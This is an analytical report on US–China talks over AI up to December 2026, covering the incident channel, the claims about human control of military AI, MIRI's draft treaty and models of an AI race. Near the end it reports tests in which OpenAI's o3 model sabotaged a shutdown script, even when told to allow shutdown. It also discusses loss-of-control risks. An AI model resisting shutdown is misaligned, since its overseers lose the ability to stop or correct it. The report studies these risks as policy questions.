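# Prospects for US–China agreement on the use of AI, and the role of the Gulf states

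## The rivals and what they have agreed so far

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and each treats the other as its chief competitor. Since 2024 their governments have talked on and off about the technology's dangers. By early December 2026 they had agreed in writing to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a direct line for reporting serious incidents. The US Treasury Secretary had also announced an understanding about AI in war. No published agreement between the two countries limits what AI either may build.

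The Gulf states (here mainly the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar) have taken no part in these talks. They matter because they have the large amounts of electricity and money that AI data centres need.

### What each party brings

The United States is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the leading developers of frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It also has the companies, above all Nvidia, that design the specialised chips these models need. People in the field call these chips and the data centres that house them "compute". Because the best chips depend on American designs, Washington can influence who gets them. It does so through export controls, which are licensing rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips, and of access to them, to other countries. In November 2026 the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could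 buy under licence was the H200, the second tier of the range, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary and the main American voice in the AI talks, said there that Chinese firms were ordering few H200s while they tried to develop their own chips. Bessent, who is an interested party, thought those efforts were "probably many years behind".

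Chinese companies trail at the frontier, by a disputed margin, but they publish the strongest open-weight models. An open-weight model is one whose developer has released its trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run or alter it. Such models spread easily, and no government can recall them. China also has a vast manufacturing industry in which to use AI. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, most of them in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026.

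The Gulf states offer capital from their sovereign wealth funds, cheap energy, and land for data centres. They need American chips, so Washington's licensing decisions affect them directly. Three days before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in November, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules again to cover overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, which could include sites in the Gulf. In the diplomacy between the two leaders, though, the region has come up for other reasons, namely Iran's nuclear programme and tolls on shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

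### The vocabulary of an agreement

Proposals for AI agreements differ in what they would restrict. A development limit would restrict how AI is built, for example by capping the compute a developer may use to train one model. A deployment norm is a shared rule, binding or not, about how countries and companies may release or use AI systems, such as testing models before release or never letting a machine order a nuclear strike. Everything the US and Chinese governments have discussed publicly since 2024 has been either a deployment norm or a more modest confidence-building measure. Confidence-building measures are steps, such as hotlines or notifications, that lower the risk of misreading a rival without limiting its forces.

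Verification means any process by which one party to an agreement can judge whether another is complying. It is very hard to leave out of a promise to abstain from something, though a promise to talk can easily do without it. None of the published US–China understandings on AI provides for verification.

"Human control" is the phrase most likely to mislead. In debates about weapons, it means that a person makes or can stop a given decision, though states disagree on how much this requires. Chinese leaders also use the phrase in a wider sense, to mean keeping AI as a whole under human direction. Endorsing human control in this wider sense does not imply accepting any rule about weapons.

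In September 2026 the Trump administration began calling AI "super intelligence", or SI, in official documents, because Trump thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. Elsewhere, "superintelligence" means AI far beyond human ability. An American text about "SI incidents" therefore covers AI incidents of any kind, and does not imply that the two governments are negotiating over superintelligence in the usual sense.

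### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government-to-government meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The meeting produced no joint statement, common project or rules, and each side published its own account. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry, including export controls on chips.

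China's delegation to the talks came mainly from the foreign ministry department that handles North America, with support from the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator. The National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American delegation, which included senior officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. Geopolitechs infers from the choice of delegates that Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had once used climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. A list of delegates is limited evidence for this, but such a difference in aims would explain why the two sides could find the meeting worthwhile and still come away with nothing specific.

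Six months later, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, the White House announced. According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time the two countries' leaders had ruled out, in formal political language, a nuclear strike decided by AI alone.

The Lima statement is narrow. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which no nuclear power had shown any wish to hand to a machine, and not the use of AI to detect an attack or advise the person deciding. It includes no way to verify compliance. But it sets out a principle for a specific military use of AI that both leaders endorsed, and the two countries have agreed to nothing similar since.

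After Biden left office in January 2025, the new Trump administration showed little enthusiasm for reviving the AI dialogue. When the two governments negotiated about AI, they argued over chips.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 restarted the talks, but the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit does not mention AI. It lists two new boards for trade and investment, 200 Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths.

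On 19 May, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two leaders had held constructive exchanges on AI and had agreed on a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo gave no date, agenda or list of participants.

American confirmation came only in television interviews. Trump told Fox News that the leaders had discussed guardrails, but that it was hard to impose them "when we are competing with each other". He then said that he wanted some. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models out of the hands of "non-state actors", and he linked the urgency to the recent jump in ability of Anthropic's Mythos model. The two governments had agreed to talk, but they described the purpose differently. Guo had spoken of developing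 and governing AI for the common welfare, and did not mention non-state actors or a protocol.

The talks took four months to begin. In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that a first session would take place shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Asia Times expected the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property to lead the agenda. Each side has told its own public that the other is negotiating from weakness. Trump said in May that America led "by a lot" and that Xi was surprised to learn it, while Chinese state media and commentators, according to Asia Times, attributed the American interest in talks to fear of losing ground to China.

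### New York and Washington, September 2026

On Sunday 20 September, Bessent met in Manhattan with Chinese officials led by He Lifeng, the vice-premier in charge of economic policy. Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out chip export controls and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. Chips had been China's main complaint in Geneva, so their exclusion marks a change in what the two sides were prepared to discuss under the heading of AI.

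Four days later, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson called the same encounter the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The spokesperson listed what the negotiators had settled on tariffs and trade councils but did not say what they had discussed about AI. The remark shows that the dialogue had moved by 2026 from the diplomats and national security staff who ran it in 2024 to the trade negotiators. These negotiators meet often and both leaders listen to them, but they do not command armed forces or inspect AI models.

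Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced the fullest written understanding on AI to date. Each government published its own text. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list, in which AI is the seventh of eight points. The two texts appear side by side below.

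| | American text, quoted by The Korea Times | Chinese text, published by Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
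| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreement to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreement to establish one for "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "AI" | No such point; "AI" throughout |

The two sides' wording is so close that the negotiators very probably worked from a common draft, which makes these few sentences the firmest part of the record since Lima. The only open disagreement is over what to call the technology. The White House announced that Xi had accepted Trump's term, but the Chinese government still wrote "AI" in the document that recorded the visit. The disagreement is trivial in itself, but it is a case where the White House announced a Chinese agreement that Chinese practice did not bear out.

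The texts commit the two governments to exchanging views and to setting up a channel, which is a confidence-building measure in the strict sense. Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which events would be serious enough to trigger the channel, or what each side would then tell the other. The section on the case for small practical steps considers how such a channel might work.

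The Chinese list ends with an item outside the eight points, an agreement that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The item does not mention AI, though a line between commanders would clearly be useful if an automated system did something its owners had not intended. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, noted that the Chinese statement gave few details. It also quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level contacts as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

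The leaders' statements differed more than their documents did. Xi stressed that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Trump also said during the visit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

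In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to use the next meeting to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His remarks describe what one side hoped to discuss, and they go well beyond the September texts, which mention neither testing nor human judgement. A week later, public statements still did not show who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

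Trump and Xi met on 19 November on the sidelines of the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Xinhua's official English account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's own view. It reports that both leaders agreed to draw up an "action plan" for a constructive relationship of strategic stability, the formula they adopted in May.

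In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, the agency's longer report in Chinese, 杨 and 王 (2026) add that Trump wanted closer cooperation in farm products, energy and "super intelligence". They use the Chinese term for "super intelligence" when paraphrasing Trump and, in an adjoining paragraph, the ordinary term for "artificial intelligence" when paraphrasing Xi. Neither report mentions military AI.

Trump's own account was looser. He told NBC that the leaders had a strong shared interest in SI and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports these remarks second-hand, and its headline presents a shared sentiment as an agreement. It also reports that Trump said the same day that he would not allow strong regulations that sought to control and suppress SI.

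A day later, after returning from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep a person involved whenever SI makes a military decision, according to AsiaOne. He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He counted this among the main achievements of the trip and said that competition over AI would not affect it.

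Bessent's three formulations describe different rules. The first covers every military decision in which AI has a part, the second only "major" actions, and the third only the launching of a major operation. A ship's defensive gun that fires on an incoming missile without waiting for an order would break the first rule and quite possibly neither of the others. Bessent is the only American official to describe the understanding in detail, and he gave it these three different scopes in one interview. The later section on military AI discusses where the line would fall and whether anyone could check it.

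Beijing did not confirm the arrangement in either of Xinhua's accounts, and no Chinese official appears to have done so in the two weeks after Bessent spoke. Xi's line about human control does not confirm it either, since it concerns AI safety in general, not weapons specifically. Udinmwen (2026) wrote on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

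An omission from an official summary does not prove that nothing was agreed. The White House left the AI dialogue out of its fact sheet in May, and the dialogue turned out to be real. Perhaps Xi agreed in conversation and Chinese officials saw no advantage in publishing it. But in May American officials, including the president, confirmed the dialogue publicly within days, and Chinese officials did not do the same in November. Most likely, the two leaders discussed the subject in general terms and Bessent later made the exchange sound more definite. Until a Chinese official repeats the claim, it is only an American report of a conversation, and it carries less weight than the Lima statement, which was formal, though much narrower.

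Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi for a separate meeting on the same day. Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) reported agreements among the three presidents on energy and "nuclear risks". It is unclear whether these address the role of AI in nuclear command, and so build on Lima.

### The November session and the Miami summit

Both September texts included a promise to hold another exchange in the AI dialogue by the end of November, but it is unclear whether one took place. The talks had still not happened by 17 November, and no separate session seems to have been reported after that. The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen may have been the exchange. The Korea Times read the American wording that way in September, and Bessent said before the meeting that it would "advance" the dialogue. If so, the second round was part of one conversation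 between the two presidents, with no published result on model testing or the incident channel. Officials could also have met without announcing it, or missed the deadline.

Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 in mid-December, at the G20 summit that Trump is hosting at his golf club in Miami. AsiaOne lists the unfinished business for that meeting as final approval of tariff cuts on some $30 billion of goods in each direction and the fate of the tariff truce. Neither government seems to have announced an AI item. The action plan promised in Shenzhen would be a natural place for one if the two sides have finished it by then, but Xinhua's reports do not indicate whether the plan will cover AI. Bessent said he was approaching Miami with "a very realistic point of view".

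## The case for a binding agreement to limit the race

Nothing that Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI would stop either from building whatever it likes. People who favour a binding agreement see this as the main defect of the talks, because they think the building is where the danger lies. Their argument has five steps:

1. Developing and releasing very capable AI in haste creates dangers that cross borders.
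2. Each country hurries because it fears that the other will get there first.
3. Both would be better off if both held back than if both raced.
4. Each can check whether the other is holding back.
5. So both would gain from a binding deal, and neither can secure that gain alone.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a detailed version of this argument, with a full draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies how advanced AI might escape human control. They use "superintelligence" in its usual sense, not the Trump administration's. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already drafted a moratorium, drawing on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

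### Danger and fear

Scher and colleagues warn that terrorists could use a capable model to develop a biological weapon, and that a sudden gain in military ability could tempt a rival to strike first. But their argument rests mainly on the danger that some company builds a system nobody can control, because such a system would threaten people everywhere. They cite expert opinion rather than try to prove that this will happen. One of their sources is a 2023 survey of people from top AI conferences, in which 38 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

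Nobody has measured this risk, though. Experts in building AI have no record of predicting catastrophes, and a government that put the chance at one in a thousand might care more about the medicines and economic growth it would give up. Scher and colleagues reply that governments already take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, for instance in the nuclear industry. They add that a halt would also reduce misuse, unemployment and the risk of war, so a government could sign without believing that humans could lose control of AI. That argument is weak, because a government worried mainly about misuse or jobs has less drastic options than stopping frontier training.

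The claim about fear is also open to dispute. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the contest with China is not a race and is not worth running. If they are right, Washington could slow down without a treaty.

Advocates can answer that countries race even when their fear of being behind is mistaken. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. When Washington learned of its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four, according to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). Inspections might have exposed the error sooner.

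Commercial gain, as well as fear, motivates the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at every kind of task. Above a certain market size, the companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Reassuring the two governments about each other would leave that commercial motive in place, so a treaty would also have to bind companies through domestic law.

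### Why rules on use might not be enough

Scher and colleagues think deployment norms take effect too late, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. A dangerous system could do harm inside the company that built it, or thieves could copy it. Governments would then have to police what every large data centre was running, which is much harder than checking whether anyone is training a new model.

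They also think a limit on compute would fail without limits on research. They use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. A fixed cap would therefore permit more capable models every year, and eventually ordinary computers would be enough to build dangerous ones.

The case for limiting development is strongest when the main worry is loss of control. If the main worry is that customers will misuse a model, testing and safeguards at release address it directly. People therefore disagree about development limits and deployment norms largely because they disagree about which danger is more serious.

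### What MIRI's draft would require

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. It measures hardware against Nvidia's H100 chip.

| Activity | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Other training | Above 10^22 FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
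| Training | Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Owning a cluster of AI chips | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Must be in a declared facility open to inspection |

The limits on training and hardware complement each other. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to reach the approval threshold and two years to reach the prohibited level. A small hidden cluster would therefore be of little use to anyone trying to evade the limits.

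The draft's cap would forbid repeating training runs that companies have already done. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Existing models could keep running. Countries would have 120 days to register their large clusters and move them into declared facilities. The draft would also require monitoring of chip factories and prohibit research into better general training methods or more efficient AI chips.

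An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It could order an inspection of a suspected site, with access due within 24 hours. But its decisions must be unanimous, so either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. The draft relies on national intelligence agencies to fill this gap.

Enforcement would begin with measures such as sanctions. As a last resort, countries could sabotage or bomb data centres, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate. The United States and China are both nuclear powers, and it is hard to imagine either keeping that promise after a strike on its own soil. A country could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters first.

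Scher and colleagues accept that the plan would end the United States' lead, sacrifice useful AI and risk exposing secrets. They also acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist, so they outline a gradual approach, starting with joint declarations and secure communication channels.

### The game in numbers

A simple game shows why holding back is difficult even when both countries would benefit. In each round, each country chooses to hold back or to race. The numbers are illustrative payoffs to the country choosing.

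| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 5 | 1 |

A single round of the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both held back.

Repeating the game can change the result. Suppose each country restrains itself until it sees the other race, and then races forever. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. Permanent restraint is worth 3/(1−d). Cheating brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + d/(1−d). Restraint is at least as good when d ≥ (5−3)/(5−1) = 0.5.

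If cheating goes undetected for k rounds, the cheater collects 5 in each, and the condition becomes d^k ≥ 0.5. The minimum d is about 0.84 when k = 4 and about 0.94 when k = 12. This means a payoff at the moment of discovery must be worth at least half as much as the same payoff today. Leaders who expect to leave office soon, or who think the race will be over within a few years, may not value the future that highly.

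Patience does not deter cheating if one round of it wins permanently. A country that cheats once and then receives 5 in every round does better than a country that receives 3, whatever the value of d. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, similarly argues that if the winner of a race to AGI takes everything, each side has reason to launch an unsafe system before its rival does.

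The intermediate cases are more hopeful. Suppose a country that cheats has a probability p of winning permanently in the first round, and is otherwise discovered, after which both countries race. Restraint then requires d(1−p) ≥ 0.5. If p is 25 per cent, d must be at least 0.67. If p is 50 per cent or more, no d below 1 is enough. This helps explain why MIRI's thresholds are low. The further both countries stop from a decisive system, the less likely a country that cheats is to reach one before the other notices.

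That protection may not last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause during which the stock of compute keeps growing. As it grows, a secret project needs less time to reach the frozen frontier, so the other country has less time to respond. In one example, cooperation can be sustained only through month 18.9. Partly for this reason, MIRI's draft would let the Council limit chip production.

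### If winning the race is also dangerous

The game changes if each country prefers mutual restraint to racing alone. Suppose racing alone is worth 2 instead of 5, because the winner may lose control of what it builds. Each country then does best to match what the other does, even in a single round, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same.

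*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is what it calls a trust dilemma. In one of its examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad. On those figures alone, abstaining is riskier than building. If verification cut the chance of China building one to below 10 per cent, abstaining would become the safer choice.

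Opponents of an agreement reject these payoffs. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, argued that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in *The Selfish Moratorium*). Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, replies that going fast is not clearly good even from a selfish point of view. Whether it is depends on how likely and how bad a catastrophe would be. Suppose racing alone is worth 5 if it succeeds, mutual restraint is worth 3 and catastrophe is worth 0. Restraint is then preferable only if the risk of catastrophe exceeds 40 per cent. If catastrophe is worth −20, the threshold falls to 8 per cent.

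*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, as saying in January 2026 that they would prefer a mutual slowdown, although Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Governments may not share this preference. Trump has said that he is reluctant to add guardrails for fear of losing the American lead.

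### When information makes a race more dangerous

In formal race models, openness does not always help. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's chance of avoiding disaster equals its safety level.

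Take two teams that regard a rival's success as no better than disaster, with capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2. The model's formulas give these risks of disaster:

- 0 if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own
- 1/3 if each knows only its own
- 5/12 if both know everything

If capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay in front, whereas if they are private, only a team that knows it is weak has reason to take that risk. This makes public information more dangerous, but private information can be more dangerous when the teams are less hostile. If hostility falls by half and capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5, the risk is about 67 per cent with public information and 78 per cent with private.

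Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, using a measure of how decisive a small lead is. A lead of half a point gives a 62 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, and a 95 per cent chance when it is 6. In their main numerical example, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness is below about 6, because countries that discover a wide gap between them compete less. Above that level, public information is more dangerous.

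These models contain no treaty, so they do not show that inspections are harmful. An enforced cap would reduce what each side could gain by cutting safety. But MIRI's draft would give both governments everything the inspectors learned. If the agreement then collapsed, each would know how close the other was, which is dangerous when small leads are decisive.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study when restraint can survive without an outside enforcer. Two companies choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed speed. Disaster becomes possible once the leader outruns that research, and it ends both companies' profits. The results fall into three ranges:

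- **Low risk:** lasting restraint fails, however quickly each company can observe the other.
- **Intermediate risk:** both racing and restraint are stable, but restraint survives only if hidden progress comes to light soon enough.
- **High risk:** restraint can survive any delay in detection.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, verification matters most when both governments consider the danger serious but not overwhelming.

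### From the premises to a treaty

The argument is that each side can check the other because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to make and hard to hide in large numbers. A later section examines the methods. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers improving algorithms on ordinary computers would be the hardest thing to detect. Their proposal relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to find such work.

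Even if every premise holds, a treaty may not be the best response. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book that helped inspire MIRI's draft. It finds that the book argues much less fully for its further claims that a treaty is the best way to avert catastrophe and that governments must adopt one now.

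Scher and colleagues address both. They argue that defensive technology may arrive too late, and that waiting would let chips spread and secret facilities appear. Their case for acting early is stronger than their case that this treaty would work, because its inspections can be vetoed and its final sanction is an attack on a nuclear power.

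## The case for keeping the lead and avoiding limits

Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would end the American lead in AI. For many people in Washington, that is reason enough to reject it. They expect Beijing to break any limit that the United States kept, and they fear China catching up more than they fear fast American progress. Several would still talk to Beijing. They disagree about how to use American strength. Some want to win and then write the rules, while others want a longer lead to allow time to make AI safe. A third proposal relies on the threat of sabotage, regardless of which country is ahead.

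### What Trump and Bessent have said

Trump has said he opposes new limits on AI because he wants to preserve the American lead and does not believe the warnings. Speaking to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that he also said the people now predicting that AI will kill everyone had said the same about global warming. *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech* (Revell, 2026) reports that he promised the United States would win superintelligence.

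Only the first reason concerns China. If AI poses no great danger, limits would be pointless even without a rival. The comparison with the climate is weak evidence that the danger is small, because a bad forecast in one field does not make forecasts in another wrong.

Two days later, before meeting Xi at the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (Naharnet, 2026), an Associated Press report, took this to mean that the American legal system would keep AI in check. American prosecutors can punish an American company after it does harm, but they have little power over a developer in China. Xi's call for human control a few hours later did not sound like agreement. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*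 (Roytburg, 2026) pointed out that Bessent had already proposed the incident channel, so in practice Trump's opposition to guardrails has left room for a confidence-building measure.

Bessent argues instead that the United States is in a position to talk because it leads. In May he said he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead. He also said that Washington would build American best practices and values into the rules and "then roll those out to the world", according to Lawder, in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. After the Shenzhen meeting he called the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reported.

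### Why limits might favour China

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) makes the fullest case against an agreement. Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They argue that American law would force American companies to obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. China also trails in models and hardware, so a general slowdown would help it catch up. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* adds that AI has no equivalent of the warship tonnage that naval treaties once limited, and that a research programme that obeys a treaty looks the same as one that breaks it.

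The difference between the two legal systems would matter much less if inspectors could check Chinese and American data centres equally well. Dodge and Hochberg think inspection is hopeless, because the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with no visible change in what its owner possesses. They would instead deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools and skilled people.

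But that policy also requires somebody to keep track of chips, and Dodge and Hochberg show how badly this works. They cite an alleged smuggling scheme in Singapore and at least eleven Chinese organisations that sought restricted chips through cloud services. Export controls can still slow China even if some chips get through, whereas a treaty with similar gaps would also hold back the United States. Even so, better ways of tracking chips would strengthen the case for both policies.

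Critics of the talks also think Beijing gains merely from holding them. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on Biden's National Security Council, concludes from the Geneva meeting that Beijing treats such dialogues as a way to obtain technology. Harding and Smith (2026), writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation in *The Trump–Xi Summit*, accept limited cooperation but oppose any outcome that strengthens China's strategic position or reduces American leverage.

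The talks so far give this complaint little support. Roytburg reported that Xi's main requests in September included looser chip controls, but the AI talks left chips out and Washington tightened its rules in November. This roughly matches McGuire's earlier recommendation to limit the dialogue to safety while keeping up the pressure.

The same fear of delay shapes the argument over rules at home. David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", warned in June 2026 that a regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which approves American medicines, could make the United States lose the AI race to China. "Every month counts", he said, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. A week earlier, Trump had signed an order creating a scheme for companies to voluntarily share certain advanced models with the government before release.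 Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees that order and a national security memorandum from the same week as a turn towards caution. The administration evidently accepts some checks, as long as they are voluntary.

These arguments rest on the belief that China would keep developing AI if the United States slowed down. The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin calls that belief "complete BS" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. Neither side can prove its point, because the United States has never slowed down.

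### Winning first and setting rules later

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, has made the fullest case in Congress for winning the AI race. In the House Select Committee on China's *The US Must Win the AI Race*, he describes a new Cold War with AI at its centre. His framework would require companies to train all frontier models in the United States, and countries that benefit from American AI to refuse military agreements with China. Under the first rule, data centres in the Gulf could run American frontier models but not train them. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that export controls were important to preserving American technological, economic and security advantages.

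Whether winning is possible depends partly on how AI develops. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* summarises an argument by Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman. If progress accelerates towards superintelligence, rivals will struggle to copy the result quickly, so the United States should enforce chip controls as strictly as it can. If progress levels off for a long time, the case for strict controls is weaker. A country can then lead for years without winning.

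Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, give other reasons to doubt that one country would pull away. As of April 2025, China had stayed within about six months of the United States for several years. They thought that China could probably steal an American model, and that it could protect enough of its nuclear weapons to deter an attack even by a country with superintelligence.

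The winner would also have to control what it built. Dodge and Hochberg themselves cite tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, on OpenAI's o3 model in May 2025. The model sabotaged a script that was meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. Dodge and Hochberg write that AI systems are developing "a mind of their own", and yet they conclude that the United States should go as fast as possible. They do not explain how it would stay in control at that speed. (They disclose that an AI model, Claude, largely wrote the part of their article that describes these tests.)

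A lead also does not protect a country against every kind of attack. Dodge and Hochberg describe a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a group backed by the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding agent for 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The group attacked about thirty targets and broke into roughly four. The attackers used an American model, so a longer American lead would have given them a better tool unless Anthropic had kept them from using it. Bessent's argument applies better to attacks with Chinese models, where stronger American models could help defenders find weaknesses first.

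This version of the case holds only if superintelligence is close and hard to copy or steal, the United States keeps control of it, and China lets this happen.

### Leading in order to buy time

McGuire instead wants a longer lead as a way to reach an agreement with China. He thinks the two countries share an interest in keeping dangerous models from terrorists, and that they will have to cooperate in the long run. But he does not expect China to accept meaningful limits while it believes it can catch up. He therefore wants the United States to first close the loopholes in its export controls, which he thinks could extend its lead from eight months to 18 or 24, and then negotiate. In his view, if China were far behind, it would welcome even modest limits on American AI, and would keep its side of the deal for fear that the United States would use its superior models to detect cheating.

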